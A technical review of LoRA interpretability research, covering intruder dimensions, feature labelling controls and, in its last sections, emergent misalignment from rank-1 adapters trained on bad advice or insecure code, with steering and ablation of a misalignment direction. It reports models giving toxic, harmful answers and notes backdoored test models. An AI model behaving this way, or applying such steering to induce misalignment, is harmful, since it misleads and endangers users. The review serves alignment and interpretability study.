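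Among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix, RoBERTa consistently had intruder dimensions at LoRA ranks up to 16, and LLaMA2-7B had them at ranks up to 256. The fully fine-tuned models had almost none, even at similarity thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, which also count vectors fairly similar to the pretrained ones. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none, and its results were close to those of full fine-tuning.

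LoRA and full fine-tuning differ less outside the strongest singular vectors. For LLaMA2-7B trained on code, the two methods produced similar numbers of intruder dimensions when the count included more of each matrix's singular vectors. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this to the large shift from ordinary language to code. If they are right, full fine-tuning can also produce intruder dimensions when the new data differ enough from the pretraining data.

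### What changes the count

In RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI at rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions but similar accuracy after five epochs. More training data also raised the count at rank 8, but at rank 1 the count settled at about the same number regardless of the amount of data. The count barely changed across five seeds, even though each seed initializes the matrix A differently.

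LoRA may produce these singular vectors partly because it concentrates its update in a few directions. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping report in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* that LoRA updates often have a much lower stable rank than their nominal rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues suspect that the product BA is a cause, because multiplying two matrices tends to exaggerate the differences between their singular values. When they froze a random A whose singular values were all 1 and trained only B, the number of these vectors fell sharply. However, ordinary LoRA starts with an A whose singular values are less equal, so the drop may come partly from the initialization.

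The choice of α also affects whether intruder dimensions appear. With α = 2r, RoBERTa had few or none at rank 64. With α = 8 at every rank, the models had them even at very high ranks, and lost more of their earlier abilities despite similar accuracy on the new task. Their updates also used fewer directions. At rank 768, the effective rank (another estimate of how many directions matter) was below 50 with α = 8 and above 100 with α = 2r, compared with above 400 for full fine-tuning.

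These comparisons do not fully isolate the effects of rank or α. In the main RoBERTa experiments, Shuttleworth and colleagues kept the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024, so with α = 2r the learning rate fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. This keeps the early weight update at about the same size, but A changes much less at high ranks, which may reduce the number of intruder dimensions. If they kept the same product with α = 8, the learning rate at rank 64 was 16 times higher than with α = 2r, which may have caused some of the extra intruder dimensions.

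The number of intruder dimensions is better evidence of the training method than of the behaviour the model learned. An auditor comparing a model trained with LoRA to one trained with full fine-tuning could find many intruder dimensions in the first and none in the second, even if both had learned the same task from the same data.

### Shrinking the vectors

An artifact of the training method can still affect the model. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on text like its original training data. The rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and this loss was 0.971 in their RoBERTa learning-rate experiment and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B. In neither model did the number of intruder dimensions correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task.

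A higher learning rate or longer training could increase both the count and the forgetting, so they also changed the vectors directly. In each matrix, they took the strongest intruder dimension, with singular value σ and singular vectors u and v, and replaced W by

W + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the component. The table gives some of their results as percentage changes from the unmodified fine-tuned model. A forgetting value of −33.2 means that the forgetting caused by fine-tuning fell by about a third.

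| Model and task | Rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 1 | −0.6 | −11.0 | −8.3 | −14.5 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |

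Shrinking the components by 30% reduced forgetting in every case and usually had little effect on accuracy. Shrinking them further could lower accuracy substantially. At λ = 0.1, RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell by 18.7% at rank 1. The vectors carry some of what the model learned about the task, but they are often stronger than the task requires.

For comparison, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank a neighbouring singular vector from the base model with a similar singular value. Forgetting increased, and accuracy fell more sharply than when they shrank the intruder dimension. The models were therefore sensitive to losing part of a strong component. The contrast between the two results is good evidence that intruder dimensions contribute to forgetting.

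It is weaker evidence that they are worse than the rest of the adapter. Lowering α after training would shrink the whole adapter and bring the model closer to the base model, so it might also reduce forgetting at little cost. Comparing the two interventions at equal accuracy would show whether the intruder dimensions deserve special blame. (The component σuvᵀ also includes a small part of the base matrix. In the example, its singular value is 22.6, whereas that of ΔW is only 20.)

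Forgetting also occurs without intruder dimensions. After training on a single task, the fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruder dimensions but generally forgot more than the LoRA models, except at high learning rates, where LoRA forgot more. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest choosing the model with fewer intruder dimensions when two perform equally well on the new task. That may be sensible for two LoRA models, but between a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one, it would often mean choosing the one that forgets more.

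LoRA's advantage also disappeared when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in sequence, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task began. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, especially at low ranks.

### When the two methods perform alike

Thinking Machines compared how well LoRA and full fine-tuning learn new data. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction-following and reasoning. It also did so in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers, even at small ranks. LoRA learned less efficiently once a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In some settings, large batch sizes (the number of examples used for each weight update) also reduced LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and raising the rank did not fix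 this.

These results are compatible with those of Shuttleworth and colleagues, who found structural differences between models of equal accuracy. Two models can learn the new data equally well and still differ in their weights and in how much they forget. Full fine-tuning is therefore a useful control when interpreting an adapter. If a fully fine-tuned model behaves the same way but lacks a pattern found in the adapter, the behaviour doesn't require that pattern.

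### Whether fine-tuning creates new features

An intruder dimension may be a direction the model already used before fine-tuning rather than a new concept. The singular vectors of W₀ aren't a list of the model's concepts, so a direction can be in use and still be far from all of them. For example, in the MLP matrix whose columns are the output vectors of individual neurons, each column is generally a mixture of many singular vectors and may have a low cosine similarity with every one of them. If fine-tuning made one neuron's output twenty times stronger, that neuron's old output vector could become an intruder dimension, even though the direction isn't new.

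*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) used SAEs to look for new features. The study trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. It then ran the base and adapted models on the same texts and trained 24 new SAEs on the differences between their activations, one for each rank at each of six layers. Each SAE had 16,384 directions. The study compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on the base model's activations.

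For each new direction, the study recorded the highest cosine similarity with any Gemma Scope direction. These maximums averaged about 0.071. The study reports an expected value of about zero for random directions and concludes that the adapter's features are geometrically separate from the base model's.

The cosine of a random pair of vectors in 3,584 dimensions has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√3,584, or 0.0167. The highest of 16,384 such cosines is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above zero, so the best match expected by chance is about 0.066. The study also compared subspaces of 256 dimensions, for which the overlap expected by chance can also be calculated.

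| Measure | Reported | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Median highest cosine | 0.066–0.067 | 0.066 |
| Mean highest cosine | 0.070–0.071 | 0.067 |
| Mean angle between subspaces | 73.7° | 77° |

Most of the new directions match Gemma Scope no better than random vectors would. They may be genuinely foreign, or many of them may have hardly changed during training. An SAE starts with random directions, and any that are never active on the training texts may stay close to where they began. The study trained each large SAE on only about a million activation vectors, which makes this plausible. Repeating the comparison with only the regularly active directions would help to test it. The few directions that do match are perhaps more interesting, since in the reported results between 38 and 97 of the 16,384 had a cosine of at least 0.3 with a Gemma Scope direction, whereas random vectors would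 give none.

The study lacks two further controls. It did not train a second SAE on the base model's activations, so we don't know how poorly an SAE would match Gemma Scope if it differed only in its seed and training run. Prasanth K acknowledges this and calls the comparison a priority for future work. The study also did not train SAEs on the changes caused by random low-rank updates. If those SAEs matched Gemma Scope equally poorly, the mismatch would not be evidence of what the adapter learned. All the adapters also used the same seed and dataset, and on the test prompts they produced the same outputs as the base model, so there is little behaviour for the features to explain.

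The study's other main result is that Gemma Scope reconstructs the activation differences worse than predicting zero would. Its error was between 1.13 and 2.46 times the size of the difference, compared with 0.34 to 0.65 for the new SAEs. But Gemma Scope was trained to reconstruct whole activations, and a difference between two activations is an unusual input even if both came from familiar text. A fairer test would reconstruct the base and adapted activations separately and subtract the results. By a later layer, the differences also include the response of the unchanged base weights to the adapter's earlier changes, although the study assumes they are purely the adapter's output, BAx.

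Related evidence suggests that SAE-like methods can make features look more exclusive or strange than they are. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues examined crosscoders, which learn one set of directions for the activations of two models together. Features found in only one model tended to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings. Experiments with toy models suggested that this probably happens because features compete for a limited number of directions, and shared features have the advantage of helping to explain both models.

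In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. Their test models included some with backdoors (behaviours that a trigger switches on) and some that had become broadly misaligned. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

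An MLP neuron works much like a rank-1 adapter. It computes one number from the input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the model's activations. Neurons are considered hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated topics. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argues that their outputs are clearer. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

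Each neuron has a counterpart in the base model, so comparing neurons avoids the problem of matching two separately trained sets of directions. It also makes continuity easier to find, because fine-tuning only changes existing neurons. A new function would have to appear as a changed neuron or a new combination of neurons, and new combinations are easy to miss when looking at neurons one at a time. Still, the neuron evidence is stronger than the SAE evidence here, because it concerns models with a known behaviour and the SAE result is very close to chance.

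*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* reports that LoRA favours features already common in the pretraining data, while full fine-tuning favours simple ones. This also suggests that intruder dimensions are a poor guide to new features, since LoRA may rely heavily on existing features even though its weight matrices contain the more unfamiliar singular vectors. A direct test would check whether the output vectors of a few existing neurons account for the write directions of intruder dimensions in the MLP layers better than they account for random directions.

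## A rank-1 adapter trained on reasoning transcripts

In a rank-1 adapter, each adapted matrix has one read direction and one write direction, so researchers don't have to choose which directions to interpret. Ward, Riechers and Shai (*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, 2025) used such an adapter to study reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 1,000 transcripts from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, then had a language model label what each read direction responds to. They conclude that the adapter's activations are as interpretable as the model's own neurons and respond to reasoning-specific behaviour.

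The adapter clearly improved the model's reasoning, but it is harder to tell whether training gave the read directions their apparent meaning, because untrained directions often get plausible labels too.

### How much the adapter recovers

Training made five passes over the transcripts, which contain roughly 10 million tokens. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the base model. Ward and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning on AIME'24 (a school mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). They also tested the adapter after removing all its MLP parts or all its attention parts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

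| Benchmark | Base model | Adapter without MLP parts | Adapter without attention parts | Whole adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 59.1 |

The whole adapter recovered 73%, 86% and 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The 73% figure, for AIME, is rough because the test has only 30 problems. The base model solved 7, the adapted model 15 and the fully fine-tuned model 18, so if the adapted model had solved one more or one fewer, the recovery would change by nine percentage points. The results fit Thinking Machines' finding that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning on small reasoning datasets.

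Removing the MLP parts of the adapter reduced performance more than removing the attention parts, but on GPQA neither half alone kept more than 28% of the adapter's gain. The two halves were trained together and seem to depend on each other, so these ablations can't divide the improvement neatly between them.

### One number per component and token

In each of Qwen-2.5-32B's 64 layers, the adapter covers three MLP matrices (the gate, up and down projections) and four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). That makes 192 MLP components and 256 attention components. Each component has one adapter activation per token, so each token has 448 activations.

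In Qwen's MLP layers, a non-linear function keeps each neuron close to zero on many tokens. An adapter component has no such function, so it adds or subtracts some of its write direction at nearly every token. Someone who looks only at the strongest activations sees a small part of the component's effect, and would miss even a large constant amount added at every token.

### From strongest examples to labels

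Ward and colleagues ran the adapted model over the whole training set and recorded the 448 activations at each token. For each component, they gave the language model gpt-5-mini the 64 passages with the strongest activations, along with the activation strengths on a scale from 0 to 10. They asked it for an explanation of at most ten words.

In the same answer, gpt-5-mini graded the component. It gave the best grade if the explanation was specific and fitted every example, and the middle grade if the explanation fitted every example but was broad or noisy. It gave the lowest grade if some examples did not fit, which suggests the component is polysemantic (responds to several unrelated things). A second model, claude-opus-4.1, then proposed categories for the explanations, and gpt-5-mini assigned each component to one.

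As a baseline, Ward and colleagues put the first 60 neurons of every MLP layer in the base model through the same procedure. About 22% of the adapter components received the best grade, roughly the same share as the neurons. The categories differed more, with adapter components responding more often than neurons to answers or solutions, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that organise a chain of reasoning. One component responded consistently to the token "Wait" and the punctuation around it, another to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to numbers that mark positions in molecule names. The researchers say they cherry-picked these examples.

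They also trained an SAE on the list of 448 activations. It had 3,584 directions and used an average of 16 per token. About 2,000 directions were ever active, and of those, 62% received the best grade and 22% the middle one. They included directions for "Hmm", for "is" used as an equals sign, and for the formula for the volume of a sphere.

The rise from 22% to 62% is hard to interpret because an SAE direction is active on few tokens by design, which may make its strongest examples look tidier. The SAE also depends on the arbitrary length of each read direction. A longer direction gives its component larger activations, so errors in reconstructing them count for more in the SAE's training. Ward and colleagues don't describe any rescaling to prevent this.

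### Why an untrained direction can look meaningful

Suppose the inputs to a layer have only two dimensions and form three tight groups, with "Wait" tokens near (4, 0), equations near (0, 3) and punctuation near (−2, −2). A random read direction, say (0.8, 0.6), has an activation of about 3.2 on "Wait", 1.8 on equations and −2.8 on punctuation. The strongest examples all contain "Wait", so the direction is easy to label. About 35% of all directions in this plane would get the same label, and nearly all the rest would get an equally clear label for equations or punctuation.

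The label also omits most of what the component does. With this read direction, an adapter would add its write direction at equations more than half as strongly as at "Wait", and subtract it at punctuation almost as strongly.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions and messier groups, so only experiments can show how often this happens. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated single neurons and random directions in the final layer of BERT, an older language model. Two annotators looked at ten sentences at a time, without knowing whether they were top-ranked or randomly chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, 82% of the sets for 33 random directions and 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences.

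With samples this small, a true difference of 20 points between neurons and random directions could have gone unnoticed. The difference from the random sentences is much too large to be chance, so the annotators weren't just finding patterns in whatever they were shown. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to sentences with similar content lying close together in BERT's activation space, much like the groups in the example.

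The labels also depended on which texts the examples came from. In text from Quora, the strongest examples for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia they were historical events with dates, and in novels they were people taking things out of pockets and bags. Ward and colleagues took all their examples from one narrow collection, the reasoning transcripts used for training, so a component that appears to detect "Wait" there might respond to something else in ordinary text.

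### Language-model labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended this kind of check to SAEs and language-model labels. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each SAE direction, then used the label to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the direction. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks. The scores differed more for small models. In a further control, they gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, and scores fell almost to chance.

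The directions from random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. A random network can also produce components as simple as one that responds to "Wait", so such a component is weaker evidence of learning than one that responds to, for example, the point where a solution revisits an assumption.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a case closer to an untrained read direction. They trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B but froze the encoder, which holds the SAE's read directions, at random values. About 30% of the resulting directions still received labels that predicted with over 70% accuracy which test passages would activate them, compared with 50% for guessing. Labels for fully trained SAEs averaged 90% accuracy.

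Their more striking result is that SAEs scored 88% when each write direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. This constraint still leaves considerable room for learning, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to the start, which is a very large overlap in a space of thousands of dimensions. So a LoRA read direction that ends up near its random start may still contain a learned component.

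### Testing labels on other text

The 22% figure for adapter components comes from a grader that was given only the strongest examples, the same ones it had used to write the label. It could not detect whether a component was also active elsewhere or was inactive on many tokens that fit the label. Scoring labels on held-out text (text not used to write them) is a harder test that can distinguish learned directions from random ones.

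Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had a language model use each direction's label to predict that direction's activations on other text, then correlated the predictions with the true activations. Learned SAE directions in a small Pythia model scored well above random directions, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. At least under this test, then, a direction does not automatically get a good label.

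Held-out scores need their own control. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests for 500 SAE directions on the website Neuronpedia. Most of the active examples were cropped to put the strongest token in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was highlighted averaged 97.9% accuracy across active and inactive examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the highlighting from the software, but the rule still scored 88.0% when he assumed random highlight positions in inactive examples.

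The remedy is to shuffle the labels between directions and score them again. On natural passages without this cropping, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. If the adapter's labels passed this test on new text, that would be good evidence that they describe the activations, though it wouldn't show that training produced the response.

### Comparing each component with its starting direction

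The neuron baseline doesn't settle that question either. Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons and random directions about equally easy to label, so an adapter component that is as easy to label as a neuron may be no easier to label than a random direction. The adapter's greater share of reasoning-related categories is stronger evidence, but training may not be the cause, because neurons also differ from adapter components in having a non-linear function. Random linear directions might also favour answers and mathematical symbols if the activations for those tokens are unusually large.

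*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis linked activity in a dead salmon to human emotions. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism being studied. A suitable comparison for an adapter is easy to set up by keeping the recorded inputs and replacing each trained read direction with its random starting value.

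If the starting direction for the "Wait" component already received the "Wait" label, training did not create that response, though it may have adjusted the write direction to use it. If the label appeared only after training, that would support Ward and colleagues' interpretation. Testing a few hundred new random directions would also give a base rate to compare with the 22%. The length of these random directions matters only in steering tests, since it doesn't affect which examples rank highest.

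### Removing the "Wait" component

Ward and colleagues removed components one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's next-token probabilities. The effects were largest in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62, and the gate matrices had the largest average effect. This identifies influential components but doesn't test whether their labels are correct. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even GPT-4's most confident labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

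A model's activations at one token help to predict the next, so the component's response to "Wait" comes too late to cause that "Wait", though it could affect what the model writes afterwards. The component's response to the punctuation before "Wait" could help to produce the word. One could test this by setting the component's activation to zero while the model writes, counting how often "Wait" appears, and comparing that with the count when an equally influential component with an unrelated label is removed instead.

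Attempts to steer the model with the adapter's directions were inconclusive. Steering had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal activation, where the model often backtracked and wrote "Wait". Steering with random directions at the same strength would help show whether this effect is specific to the adapter.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) later went further with causal tests. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, they trained small networks to imitate the changes that reasoning training had made to the MLP layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These networks consist of features that, like neurons, are active on only some tokens. On held-out transcripts, the features' labels had detection scores of 0.82 to 0.84 on the strongest examples but only 0.69 to 0.73 on a uniform sample of active text, where chance is 0.50. Only 8.6% of the features appeared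 directly related to reasoning.

Hu, Ward and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "Wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing them shortened the model's answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the original reasoning model also shortened its answers but slightly reduced its accuracy. If hesitation is spread this widely in the rank-1 adapter too, removing the "Wait" component alone could have little effect even if its label is correct. It would then make sense to remove all the components with hesitation labels together and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of other components of similar influence.

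## The misalignment direction in a rank-1 adapter

The reasoning adapter had 448 components, which made it hard to trace a behaviour to any one of them. But a single rank-1 component can be enough to produce emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct gave toxic answers to general prompts after this training. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not have this effect.

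Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from this data in which a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education and the answer recommends cryptocurrency instead. Researchers then usually test the model with eight open questions on other subjects. A second language model scores each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

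### One adapter is enough

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained the 48-layer model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice. With rank-32 adapters on all 336 attention and MLP matrices, 18.8% of its answers were misaligned. With only nine rank-1 adapters, each on the MLP down projection of a different layer, the figure was 11.25%. A single rank-1 adapter at layer 24 also produced misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice.

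The down projection adds its output to the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The adapter adds s(a·x)b to that output, where x is the input to the down projection, a is the read direction, b is the write direction and s is a scaling factor. So b acts as a steering vector whose strength varies from token to token. Soligo and colleagues compare this to an if-then rule, in which a sets the condition and b the response.

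To look for such conditions, they sorted the nine-adapter model's answers into four groups by whether each answer was medical and whether it was aligned. They then trained classifiers to tell pairs of groups apart using only the nine adapter activations. Guessing between two equal groups would be 50% accurate. Every classifier was over 60% accurate, and the best, which separated aligned from misaligned medical answers, reached 69%.

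Two of the nine adapters accounted for most of the separation between medical and non-medical misaligned answers, while six others separated misaligned from aligned answers outside medicine. Steering with subsets of the adapters supported this division. However, the medical answers came from questions with added context such as "I am a doctor", so the two medical adapters may respond to medical vocabulary in general. As with the reasoning adapter, random read directions would make a useful comparison.

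### The mean-difference direction

Soligo and colleagues also looked for a misalignment direction in the model's activations, without using the adapter weights. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of misaligned answers and of aligned answers, and subtracted:

v = mean(misaligned) − mean(aligned).

To steer, they added a multiple of v to the residual stream of the original chat model, which has no adapter. Adding it at a single middle layer made up to 50% of answers misaligned. To ablate, they replaced each activation h by

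h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂,

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. In the nine-adapter model, removing each layer's own direction reduced misalignment from 11.25% to zero. Removing one layer's direction everywhere reduced it to 1%.

The direction can therefore strongly influence the behaviour, but it can also include other differences between the two groups of answers. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) warn that the similar directions they computed in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* may also encode content or style. For example, when Soligo and colleagues computed the direction only from answers that referred to gender, both misaligned and aligned, steering with it could make every misaligned answer sexist. Their directions for gender, medicine and finance still had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction.

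### Removing the direction from B and from the residual stream

Adding either b or v makes the model misaligned, but the two vectors are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.04 at layer 24. Two random vectors in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.014, so the small overlap is probably more than chance.

The subtraction may explain part of this. Both groups of answers come from an adapted model, so it cancels anything an adapter adds equally to both. Suppose s = 1 and the adapter activation averages 5 on misaligned answers and 4.8 on aligned ones. The adapter then adds 5b to the misaligned average and 4.8b to the aligned one, so it contributes only 0.2b to v. An adapter that added the same vector to every token would contribute nothing to v, even if it caused all the misalignment.

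Soligo and colleagues tested the overlap by removing v from b and changing nothing else, which reduced misalignment by 30%. Removing v from the whole residual stream at layer 24 instead reduced it by 76%. They infer that the two vectors share a relevant direction, but that v contains only part of what makes b effective.

The 30% fall is surprisingly large, because removing a component with a cosine of 0.04 leaves b with 99.9% of its length. If misalignment rose in proportion to the strength of a push, v would have to be 7.5 times as effective as b per unit of length (0.30/0.04). Alternatively, the misalignment rate may rise so steeply with strength that a slightly weaker push lowers it substantially. Removing a random direction that has the same overlap with b would be a useful control.

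The gap between 30% and 76% needs a different explanation. Write h₀ for everything in the residual stream at the end of layer 24 except the adapter's contribution, and b′ and h₀′ for b and h₀ after the removal of v. The two interventions then give:

```
v removed from b only:         h₀   +  s(a·x)b′
v removed from the stream:     h₀′  +  s(a·x)b′
```

The adapter's contribution is the same in both lines. The only difference is the part of h₀ along v, and this model has no adapter before layer 24, so for the same text h₀ is the same as in the original chat model. The extra fall in misalignment must therefore come from removing something the chat model's own weights put there, perhaps a response to misaligned words earlier in the answer. (This assumes that the removal takes place after the adapter has acted.)

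The 76% figure is good evidence that the behaviour depends on v, but it doesn't measure how much of the adapter's effect runs along v. The 30% figure is more relevant to that question. Setting the component along v to its average on aligned text, instead of to zero, would help show whether the larger effect is specific to misalignment.

### Why dissimilar vectors can have similar effects

Soligo and colleagues also steered the model with b and v separately and compared the resulting changes in later layers. These changes had a cosine of 0.42, much higher than with random vectors. Later layers can bring two vectors together in this way if they amplify the little that the vectors share. Suppose they multiply the first number of a vector by 4 and leave the other two alone:

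| | b | v | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| At layer 24 | (0.2, 0.98, 0) | (0.2, 0, 0.98) | 0.04 |
| In later layers | (0.8, 0.98, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0.98) | 0.40 |

If only the first number affects whether an answer is harmful, b and v have exactly the same effect on behaviour, although nearly all of each vector's length comes from its other numbers.

This is also why the words nearest to a B vector are weak evidence. To find them, one compares b with the vectors the model uses at its output to score each possible next token, and lists the closest matches. In the example, the list for b would depend mostly on its second number, which doesn't affect the behaviour, and v would get a different list. The comparison also skips all the layers between the adapter and the output. Sinister words in the list may be a useful hint, but their absence wouldn't show that the adapter is harmless.

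Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make a more general argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small steering vector v changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that depends on the model and the prompt. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and no behavioural test can show which one is "the" direction. For traits such as politeness, they also compared mean-difference vectors with vectors extracted by principal component analysis. The pairs had cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32 but similar scores on trait classifiers.

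The model's outputs could differ even when the classifiers' scores were similar. Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested adding a perpendicular vector as long as v itself. This changed the model's next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering with v had, although smaller perpendicular vectors had barely changed the classifiers' scores. The experiments therefore support a weaker conclusion than the proof, namely that different vectors can have similar effects on one measured trait.

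### Transfer between datasets and ranks

If all misaligned models use the same direction, removing the direction found in one model should also reduce misalignment in another. Soligo and colleagues took v from the model with nine rank-1 adapters trained on medical advice and removed it from a model with rank-32 adapters trained on extreme sports. Misalignment fell from 20.2% to 4.5%, even though the models differed in both training data and adapter rank.

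Two projects from 2026 took directions from insecure code and removed them from models that had learned bad medical advice through full fine-tuning, with less success. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used Qwen2.5-32B, and Li and colleagues used Olmo-3.1-32B.

| Misaligned model | Direction removed | Misaligned before (%) | Misaligned after (%) |
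|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, sports, rank 32 | Medical, from nine rank-1 adapters | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 32B, medical | Its own | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| Qwen 32B, medical | Random | 21.4 | About 22 |
| Qwen 32B, medical | Insecure code | 21.4 | No reduction |
| Olmo 32B, medical | Its own | 4.48 | 1.30 |
| Olmo 32B, medical | Insecure code | 4.48 | 15.28 |

The successful transfer was between two advice datasets, while both failures were from code to advice. In Olmo, the medical and code directions had an average cosine of −0.04, so removing the code direction barely changed the medical one, yet it more than tripled misalignment. Li and colleagues did not report the effect of removing a random direction, so it is unclear whether this increase is specific to the code direction.

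High cosines between directions can also be misleading. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two directions computed from averages may both lie mostly along the same high-variance direction for unrelated reasons. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99. If the first number normally varies ten times as much as the others, dividing it by ten gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.5. Whitening rescales the whole space in this way.

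Drake and Eberstadt found that whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest whitened cosine between datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice. Code directions from different training seeds had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so randomness in training cannot explain the low cosines between datasets. They conclude that each dataset has a largely separate direction with a small shared part.

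### Shared representation or shared data

The directions may converge because the base model already represents bad behaviour in a form that fine-tuning can easily strengthen. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in a follow-up, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, by training a model to give bad medical advice while penalising any change in its answers on other subjects. The model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions, so it is possible to learn the narrow behaviour alone. But general misalignment fitted the medical data better with smaller weights, and when they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned. The results held for a single steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. The published version, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment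 is Hard*, adds that the general direction has more influence than the narrow one on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

Drake and Eberstadt provide further evidence for a shared representation. When they added a direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining, 2.83% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but a sentiment direction did not produce it either. The direction also distinguished misaligned from aligned answers in the activations of the base model, before any instruction training. This is weaker evidence, because a base model can detect harmful text without being disposed to write it.

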